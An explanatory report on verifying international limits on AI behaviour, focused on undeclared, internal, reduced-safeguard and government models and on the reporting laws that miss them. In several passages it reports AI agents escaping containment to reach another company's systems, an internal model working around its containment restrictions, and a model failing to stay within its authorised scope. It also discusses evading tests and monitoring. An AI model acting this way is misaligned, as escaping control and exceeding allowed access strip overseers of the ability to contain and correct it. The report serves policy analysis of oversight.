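# Undeclared and internally used AI models: the gap in verifying international limits on AI behaviour

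## What does testing a model's behaviour prove, and what does it leave out?

Many proposals for international rules on artificial intelligence would limit what an AI system may do or be able to do. A rule might forbid systems that copy themselves without permission, or that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a limit is called a behavioural red line. The obvious way for a state to show that it respects one is to submit its AI models for testing, which is called behavioural verification. This differs from approaches that count AI chips or cap the size of training runs. Its gap is that inspectors can only test the models they know about.

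Suppose a state signs an agreement limiting how AI models behave and submits the model that its leading company sells to the public. The verifier, which may be another state or an international body, tests the model for weeks, and it passes every test. The same state's defence ministry runs a stronger model on a closed network, and nobody has told the verifier about it. The test results are sound, but they apply only to the model that was submitted.

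### What the tests are tests of

The AI models at issue consist of weights, a very large set of numbers stored in files. To train a model, the developer runs data through thousands of AI chips, usually for months, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Running the finished model also takes chips, and anyone with enough of them and a copy of the weights can do it. "Compute" refers to the processing in both stages.

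Nobody can yet determine how a model will behave by inspecting its weights. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a panel of independent scientists judged that current techniques for understanding the inner workings of advanced models are inadequate for verifying those workings to another party. Evaluators therefore test the model by giving it tasks, trying to elicit the forbidden behaviour and recording what it does.

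What counts as forbidden is still a matter of proposals. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, drew up a list in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines:

- AI systems should not be capable of copying or improving themselves unless humans explicitly approve and help. This extends to creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
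- No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to execute, autonomously, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

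The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials received it enthusiastically, but the list does not bind any government.

Some of these lines are easier to test than others. The ones on copying, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is able to do, so an evaluator can try to elicit the behaviour in a laboratory. The line on power seeking limits what a system does, and it also depends on how "unduly" is interpreted. IDAIS acknowledged that someone would still have to turn the lines into working tests. More than two years later, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) were still examining how to turn governance goals into checkable claims in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Red lines can also cover harmful uses of AI by people, as the World Economic Forum (2025) points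 out. Model tests help less with these, since what a ministry later does with a model can't be seen from its test scores.

An agreement could limit inputs instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Verifiers of that agreement would mostly monitor chips and training runs.

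Even if the red lines are clear and the tests are good, a pass supports only the claim that the tested model did not do the forbidden thing on the given tasks under the given conditions. That claim is less secure when the verifier can access only a public product. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that a dishonest operator might recognise a test from its prompts or source internet address and spoof the answers, though they think recognising tests may be difficult. They also note that checks on public products miss whatever is not public, such as disinformation farms, cyberattack operations and unsafe research.

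### Secret, undeclared and non-compliant models

Whether a company keeps a model secret is a separate question from whether the model breaks a rule. A company might use a model only among its own staff, which is called internal deployment, and declare it to the verifier, whose tests find nothing wrong. That model breaks no rule, even though the public cannot use it. Another company might sell a model to millions of people, declare it, and then learn from the tests that it can copy itself. That model crosses a red line, even though the company hid nothing.

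An undeclared model is one that a state or company must report under an agreement but has not. Failing to report it is a violation even if the model is harmless and would have passed every test.

Keeping a model internal is not in itself a violation, but internal models can do harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists this among several incidents that happened before the systems reached customers, so testing only products on sale would have come too late.

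Under the definition above, there are probably no undeclared models today, because no international agreement appears to require states to declare any. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wants it within a year and with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The Barbados summit where he spoke did not aim for a treaty or binding rules (Mediafax, *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*). *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes a more formal plan, which is also only a proposal. Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold a dialogue and that humans should stay involved in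 military decisions that use AI. No written statement from their talks includes the agreement on military decisions (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

The closest thing to an international duty to declare models is a proposal that, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, computer scientists are discussing. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out compute would check for the notice before granting access. IDAIS also called for registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Its later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would have developers show that the systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross the red lines, which would cover models that are never sold. But under both IDAIS statements,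 developers would answer to their own governments. Registration in China would show the Chinese government what models Chinese companies have, but the United States would learn this only if China passed the information on and the United States had some way to check it.

### Four claims, of which model tests check one

If states sign an agreement with a duty to declare, the verifier must determine whether each state's declaration is true and whether it includes everything it should. Nuclear inspectors call these correctness and completeness, and problems with completeness led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to adopt its Additional Protocol in 1997.

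Baker and colleagues took an IAEA framework as their starting point and adapted it to AI. Their version tracks the use of compute. Organisations with large clusters of AI chips would declare which clusters they own and what they use them for, including the weights, data and code involved, through technology meant to keep those secrets from leaking. "Large" here means the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. The verifier then has to establish four claims:

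- 1A: the declared uses are accurate. The state really did train the model it says it trained, and the outputs really come from the model it names. Declared uses that have nothing to do with AI need checking too.
- 1B: the declared uses, taken as accurate, comply with the rules. A state might openly declare a model that lacks a required approval, or training data that includes prohibited biological sequences, and hope that nobody notices.
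- 2A: the declared clusters have no large undeclared uses. A data centre could report one job and give a good part of its chips to another.
- 2B: no large undeclared clusters exist, whether inside a known data centre, at a separate site, or spread over many small ones.

If all four claims are true, then logically the state cannot have broken the rules through large-scale use of compute. The uncertainty is in how well a verifier can establish each claim.

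Model tests address 1B. They do not establish 1A, because a state could submit weights that pass the tests and run different weights under the same name. They do not address 2A or 2B at all. The defence ministry's model from the opening example is a 2A problem if it runs on chips that the verifier knows about and a 2B problem if it doesn't, and better tests would not expose it in either case. Baker and colleagues write that one could have a perfect set of evaluations and still "be unaware of hidden models that should be tested".

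Some agreements could work despite this gap. If the rule is only that a company must have a particular model tested before selling it widely, the verifier needs to know that the tested model is the one on sale and that it passed, but doesn't need to look for secret data centres. Baker and colleagues accept that narrower claims let a verifier skip or simplify some of the four checks. The Beijing red lines, however, apply to every AI system. A single failed test is enough to show that someone has crossed one, but even if every declared model passes, the results cannot rule out a violation by an undeclared model.

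### The weakest check sets the strength of the whole

A state that wants to cheat needs only one way to do it, and it will presumably choose the one where it is least likely to get caught. Write p for the probability that the verifier detects a violation of a given claim. The probability of detecting a well-chosen violation is then roughly

$$P = \min(p_{1A},\ p_{1B},\ p_{2A},\ p_{2B})$$

With invented values of 0.9 for 1A, 0.95 for 1B, 0.6 for 2A and 0.2 for 2B, the regime as a whole would catch a careful cheat about one time in five. Spending money to raise the quality of the model tests from 0.95 to 0.99 would not improve those odds, because the cheat would never submit the offending model.

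Baker and colleagues attach caveats to this argument. The least-watched route may also be the most expensive. A secret data centre costs much more than a doctored test, and a state might accept a higher risk of detection to save money. The formula also assumes that the state knows which check is weakest, which it may not. A state could also split its violation, drawing some compute from a declared data centre and some from a hidden one. If the verifier had an independent 15% chance of noticing each half, it would have about a 28% chance of noticing at least one, which is higher than the 20% above. But smaller violations are harder to detect, and at 5% each the combined chance falls below 10%. Baker and colleagues propose a buffer, such as halving the threshold for "large-scale" in each check, so that each half of a split violation would still count as large-scale.

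Model tests are still necessary. Without them, 1B would be the weak link, since a state could openly declare a dangerous model and nobody would know it was dangerous. Once the tests reach a certain quality, though, other factors limit confidence.

### Why absence is hard to prove

2A and 2B are claims that something does not exist, which are hard to prove. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it has to assemble a lot of evidence of different kinds, and doubt will remain. Similarly, a state can give a credible account of what a particular team does, but it will struggle to show that no other team is doing the forbidden work elsewhere.

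A milder version of the problem arises in testing. If evaluators fail to get a model to copy itself, the model may be unable to, or they may not have tried hard enough. IDAIS addressed this by putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. This is demanding but coherent, because the developer has the model and can keep working on the evidence, whereas a developer has no such evidence to submit for a model that does not exist.

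This is as much a problem for honest states as for the verifier. Verification is supposed to detect and deter violations, but Harack and colleagues stress that it should also let compliant states demonstrate that they comply. A state with no secret model gets the same clean report on its public model as a state with a second model in its defence ministry. An agreement can shift some of the burden by treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, which Baker and colleagues note is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation. But this works only for places the verifier already knows about.

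Verification usually starts from declarations, according to Harack and colleagues, because a declaration contains a limited number of concrete claims that inspectors can check. Inspectors also look for omissions and inconsistencies, partly to find cheating and partly to make it look risky. Inputs such as compute are finite, so the more of a state's chips verifiers can tie to permitted work, the fewer remain for anything else.

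This last method sets an upper limit on what a state could be hiding, which model tests cannot do, but that limit may still be high. Suppose a state owns chips equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, a common unit of AI capacity, and the verifier accounts for 95% of their work. The remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 H100s, which is still large-scale under Baker and colleagues' definition of "thousands" of chips. The calculation also leaves out chips that the state made in secret. Harack and colleagues concede this, but they add that money and skilled people committed to known chip production are not available for secret production, so a verifier might at least estimate how large the secret production could be.

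Most of the methods that Baker and colleagues consider might also miss a powerful model running on a modest number of chips, and they acknowledge that such a model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous.

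## Which powerful models are kept out of public view?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had ever made widely available. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published five days later, the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August and had set it to work on famous open problems in mathematics on 1 September. OpenAI described this internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". An inspector who tested only the OpenAI models on sale that week would apparently have missed the company's most capable one.

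OpenAI broke no international duty to declare models, since there seems to be none. But the episode gives some idea of what a verifier would miss by testing only public products. The models and versions that the general public cannot use fall into four groups:

- Pre-release models, which a company uses internally before it sells them.
- Unreleased models, which a company uses internally and has not released, whether or not it means to.
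- Reduced-safeguard versions, which a company gives only to selected customers.
- Government versions, which a company builds for a government or installs on a government or classified network.

Outsiders often can't tell a pre-release model from an unreleased one until the company either publishes it or gives it up.

### How far ahead the internal models are

One measure of the gap is the time between a model's internal use and its public release. On 1 August the software developer Simon Willison (2026) linked to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented solutions to ten old problems. OpenAI had found them with "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Astra's public release came 33 days later. The real interval must be longer, because OpenAI had to run the model on the problems and prepare the proofs before announcing the results.

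Safety checks account for part of that interval. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, after the Hugging Face incident in July the company introduced tests that could block a model from internal use if it did not behave as intended. OpenAI made Astra models more broadly available to its staff as coding agents only after a period of restricted use. "Internal use" can therefore mean that a large part of a company does its daily work with a model that nobody outside has access to.

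The gap in ability is harder to measure, but a few figures are available. OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached customers on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives the results of an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra got the target to run an attacker's code in 53.5% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%. Until the day of release, this was roughly the gap between an internal OpenAI model and the company's best public one, in a skill directly relevant to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, however, no model succeeded against a fully protected target.

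On 3 November OpenAI published another comparison, using the engineering benchmark BenchCAD 2.0, whose tasks include rebuilding mechanical parts in three dimensions. An unnamed internal model averaged 0.875, against 0.594 for GPT-6 Astra, as 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026). The internal model's score is about 47% higher, but this is only one benchmark, and the scores come from the company that built both models. These results can't support a general estimate of how far ahead the internal models are.

 

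According to the same news report, some developers saw GPT-6.2 Astra in their usage statistics from 31 October, while the menu still offered them only GPT-6 Astra. They guessed that OpenAI was quietly routing some requests to the new model, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. If they were right, some customers who selected GPT-6 Astra were using GPT-6.2 Astra under that name, which bears on claim 1A, that declared uses are accurate.

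### Models that stay inside

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that when some staff began using the model, it did unwanted things that existing tests had not caught, such as working around the restrictions meant to contain it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows whole sessions rather than single actions. It then restored limited access, which had lasted several weeks by 20 July.

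Over at least two months, OpenAI used this model internally, suspended it, and then resumed using it. Outsiders learned of the suspension from OpenAI, and only after it had ended. The failures appeared only in use, which suggests that a developer's own tests beforehand are not enough.

In September, OpenAI used a model it was still training to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. It ran a group of about 10,000 copies of the model at once, and they arrived at a proof after about 88 hours. During the effort, OpenAI replaced the model with a further trained version. This makes the model hard to declare, because the weights in use on 5 September differed from those of 1 September, and OpenAI was still training them. The training start date may also be misleading. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that on 28 August it restarted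 a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had held back for safety reasons. If this was the same run, as the matching date suggests, the "new" model probably built on earlier training.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, apparently the same one. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI was working on a release but gave no date. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Many others still await independent checking. But a good number of the manuscripts include proofs that a computer can check, so it would be hard to dismiss the model's ability altogether.

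OpenAI disclosed much less about the model itself. An advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to reveal the model, prompts and compute behind such results, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the compute and the number of problems attempted. It did not publish the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A verifier cannot learn from the 722 manuscripts, however good they are, whether the model can copy itself or mislead its designers.

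OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. OpenAI did sell a smaller model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. Shelving a release doesn't delete the weights, so a developer can still study the model or train a successor from it. This may be the most worrying kind of unreleased model for a verifier, because it was withheld for failing a test.

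The dates that OpenAI has given allow only minimum intervals:

| Model | Internal use, at the latest | Public release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | May 2026 | None by 20 July | About two months or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 33 days |
| Mathematics model | 1 September 2026 | None by 6 October | At least 35 days |

GPT-6.2 Astra may or may not be the mathematics model under its commercial name. If it is, the mathematics model was released 77 days after 1 September.

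These cases are also a skewed sample. OpenAI had a reason to publicise a model that solved famous problems, and Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) raises the possibility that such results could help the company ahead of its planned stock market launch. The owner of a model that is good at something less presentable, such as finding flaws in a rival's software, would have no similar reason to publicise it. The public cases show that unreleased models exist and can be well ahead of released ones, but they don't show how many there are.

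### The same model with fewer safeguards

Some restricted models are nearly the same as public ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. They are the same underlying model, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Any customer can buy Fable, while Mythos is available to organisations that pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes and to business customers through a security product. Both cost the same.

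OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers when it released the model, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's safety site, *Deployment safety*, also lists a separate report for a model called GPT-6 Cyber.

These versions are openly acknowledged, and Anthropic publishes a price for Mythos. But a test of the public version can give the wrong answer about whether a system crosses the agreed line. If an evaluator asks Fable to carry out a cyberattack and a safeguard blocks the request, the evaluator learns that Fable's customers will have trouble getting such help. The Beijing red line, however, concerns what a system can do, and the same abilities may be available to Mythos customers with less obstruction. An honest declaration would have to include Mythos, and evaluators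 would have to test the version with the fewest safeguards.

The published figures don't show how much the safeguards matter. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 10.2% more known software vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is a different model, so the figure combines the effects of weaker safeguards and greater ability. Comparing Mythos with Fable on the same test would separate the two effects.

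Every developer also has a version of its model without the surrounding filters, which no customer gets. OpenAI runs its benchmark tests for harmful content on this version to learn how the model itself behaves. This is sensible, and a verifier would want the same access. But even a company that sells only a heavily guarded product has the unguarded model, and so does anyone who steals the weights.

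### Why a company might keep its best model to itself

So far the stated reasons for withholding models have been safety, unfinished training or the risk of misuse. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argued that competition would give companies another. They work mostly at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Their argument has roughly four steps:

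1. The scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company are its researchers. A model that can do part of their work is therefore worth more to the company than one that can do most other jobs.
2. The company that has the best model can use it to build the next one sooner, and can then use that one in turn. Whoever is ahead gets further ahead.
3. Selling the model gives competitors some of the benefit and shows them how far the company has come. The leader therefore has a reason to sell less, or to sell weaker models.
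4. More and more of the best systems will serve only their developers, perhaps for as long as anyone uses them.

Stix and colleagues had little evidence of secret models when they wrote their paper. They cited Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, and a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would soon write almost all code. Neither example requires a secret model, since a company could write code with the model it sells. They also acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies used models internally.

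The 2026 documents support the first step better. OpenAI's long-horizon model devised a new way to adjust the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. The new method significantly improved results on a public benchmark for training a small language model. This is real AI research, though on a small scale. Axios reported that other models played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6.2 Astra, a first for OpenAI. Astra then reached the level that OpenAI calls High for AI self-improvement, meaning it can contribute to improving AI systems.

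The third step also has some support. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report as saying that with GPT-6.2 the company strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company that worries about distillation already accepts that selling access to its models can help rivals catch up.

However, OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers, even though the argument for keeping models internal applies most strongly to those that help to build better models, as this one does. OpenAI describes it as the first model at the High level that it has deployed externally, so the company may have kept an earlier one internal, which would partly support Stix and colleagues. For now, at least, the release counts against the prediction that companies will stop selling such models.

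### The pressure to sell

Competition seems to discourage companies from holding back their best models. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models, and the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max. Anthropic and OpenAI each cut the price of their top public model by 20%, to $8 per million tokens (the units of text by which companies bill) for input and $40 for output. A company that had held back its best model during those ten days would have had to compete with an older one or accept fewer customers. Sales also help pay for the chips needed for the next model, so a company can't easily give them up for the sake of research without eventually slowing that research.

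This pressure works against keeping a model inside for years. It does much less against keeping it inside for weeks or months, and a short head start can be worth having. Let L be the time that a company uses a model before releasing it, and let s be the speed of its research with that model relative to the speed its rivals reach with the best public one. The lead gained is then about

$$G = (s - 1)\,L$$

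If L is 11 weeks and s is 1.5 (both invented for illustration), the company gains five and a half weeks. On release day its rivals can buy the same model, and the lead stops growing unless the company already has a better model in internal use, as OpenAI did in September 2026. A company in that position can sell every model it makes and still always be one model ahead of the public. For a "winner takes all" outcome, s or L would also have to stay large enough for the lead to keep growing while rivals use their own internal models in the same way.

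I doubt outsiders can settle this from public documents, and a verifier may not need to. A regime that tests only public models will miss the newest one whether its owner holds it back for six weeks or six years. The length of the delay affects how much harm the model could do before release and how long an inspector would have to find it.

### Government and classified versions

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies have no customers, so they do not face the commercial pressure that leads companies to reveal their models. Most public information about military and intelligence models comes from companies that want to publicise a contract.

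In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. The company said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them, and that only people who work in classified environments had access. It also said the models refuse less often when a user gives them classified material, so in this one respect they are less restricted than the public versions. In January 2025 OpenAI had instead agreed to put a copy of one of its commercial reasoning models on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories.

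These announcements show that American agencies use models on networks that foreign inspectors could not expect to enter. They are well over a year old, and several generations of models have come out since. They do not reveal which models run there now, whether an agency has trained its copy further on secret data, or whether any agency has built a comparably strong model itself. A verifier who had tested the commercial Claude could not assume that the results hold for Claude Gov.

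China's official record is even vaguer. The government's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said intelligent warfare was on the horizon, which shows an interest in military AI, but it identified no model or network. Talks between Washington and Beijing about keeping humans involved in military decisions suggest that both governments expect their forces to use AI, but again identify no system. The Chinese military also may not need a developer's help, because several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, and anyone can copy those to a closed network and train them further without telling the company.

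Strider, an American firm that sells intelligence on state-backed threats to companies and governments, has reported on Chinese data centres. Its business depends on customers who take those threats seriously, so its findings need confirmation from a source with less at stake. Even a confirmed data centre would show only that China has the chips, not which models run on them.

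## Does any law require hidden models to be reported?

A few laws require some reporting. California requires its largest AI developers to tell a state office about the risks of models they use internally, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In Europe and China, a company's duties depend mainly on whether it offers a model to others. No regime described here requires a government to report its own models to another government.

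A verifier needs to know what triggers each law's reporting duty (training a model, using it internally or releasing it), who receives the information, and whether military and intelligence systems are exempt.

### American states and internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including any later training of the same model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, whether or not it plans to sell the model. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

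One of these concerns internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This covers only harm the model contributes to by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

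This is closer to a duty to declare models than anything that exists between countries. But the act only requires companies to report their risk assessments. They don't have to list their internal models or say how large or capable those models are, so a company with six could apparently send one summary without revealing how many it has. A company cannot simply decline to assess the risks, because it must publish a framework describing how it manages risks from internal use and then follow it, although it writes that framework itself.

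Because the summaries are due only every three months, a company could also start using a model just after sending one and have it on sale before the next is due. OpenAI is known to have used GPT-6 Astra for 33 days before release.

Developers must separately publish a transparency report when they release a model. "Release" means making the model available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation, so a purely internal model needs no such report. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, including those that arise from internal use, but the definition is narrow. If an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, it would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

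The emergency office keeps the summaries confidential, and the act gives it no right to inspect a company for models that the summaries omit. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates the act, but someone has to discover that it is false. The act protects some employees who speak up. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this category.

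New York's law is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Companies will send their summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must approve any alternative schedule. That office may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's act provides for forwarding incident reports and employees' reports, but does not mention forwarding the summaries on internal use.

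New York also forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Because the rule covers development, it applies even before a model is released. The statement has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. The office can ask for more information and write rules on further reporting, so it could perhaps turn this register of companies into a register of models. Even then, the act would reach only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

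Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires similar summaries, which go to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state requires, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

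The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the act and whether its internal controls are adequate. Under an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor would see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company could forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The state would receive a redacted report.

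Such an auditor might notice that a company had assessed the risks of an internal model but left the assessment out of its summary. That would be a modest check on completeness, which California lacks. But the auditor works from the company's own records and has no duty to search for models missing from them.

### Duties that depend on release

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* ties its duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model in the EU for commercial distribution or use, paid or free. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their compute well in advance, so the Commission could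 hear about a model meant for the European market while the company is still training it.

A powerful model that stays entirely inside a company probably falls outside the articles, because they apply to providers that place models on the market. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes, is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. The same recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. These two statements are in tension, and a recital can guide interpretation but cannot create a duty by itself.

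The law is even less clear about models that help to build a commercial product. Other models helped to supervise the training of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example. If OpenAI had kept one of them internal, one lawyer could argue that it was essential for providing a product, and another could reply that customers never used it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail to the act and gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories undertake to assess systemic risks during development as well as after release, but their main safety report on a model is due to the Commission's AI Office only when they place the model on the market.

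China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, do not require companies to report models they keep internal. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. China also has an AI safety governance framework, now in version 3.0, but it is not binding.

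President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the US government about their training of very powerful models. Because the requirement applied to training, it would have covered models that developers never meant to sell. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a review that is voluntary for developers. It lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before their public release, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The order also includes classified benchmarking of AI models, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. Federal agencies may therefore learn much more about some models than the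 public does. In a coalition letter of 9 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) was still asking Trump to publish the framework for the review.

Even a developer that cooperates fully with this review could use a model internally before the government sees it. If a model has no planned release date, it is also unclear when the review would start.

### Military and intelligence systems

The clearest exemption is in Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, which excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of the type of entity using them. A private contractor can therefore benefit as well as a ministry. Recital 24 justifies the military exclusion partly by the EU treaty, which leaves national security to the member states.

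The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A system that an army shares with a civilian agency may not qualify, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. The company that sells the underlying model commercially also keeps its duties for the commercial version. But a model that a defence ministry runs only for defence is clearly excluded.

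The American state laws in California and New York exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, as did the earlier Illinois text. New York also defines a developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation, so its law doesn't require a federal laboratory to report a model it trains itself.

A company that supplies a model to an agency is only partly exempt. Making a new frontier model available to a government customer seems to count as deployment under California's act, which would require a transparency report. But the company may redact the report to protect national security, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the company's federal contract. A foreign government could learn from such a report that a special version exists, but it could not count on learning much else, or even on a report existing.

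China's Interim Measures similarly leave out models on military networks, even without a military exemption, because they apply only to services offered to the public.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty between states. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence and most research and development on systems not yet available for use. It also lets states exclude activities that protect their national security interests, provided that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

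The convention requires each party to report to the others, through a Conference of the Parties, on how it implements the treaty. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to having states inform one another. However, the reports cover measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a state could report fully without mentioning any model.

### What companies promised in September 2026

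On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. These evaluators could learn about unreleased models, but that depends on what the company lets them see. Neither pledge by itself entitles a government to their findings or stops the company from ending the arrangement.

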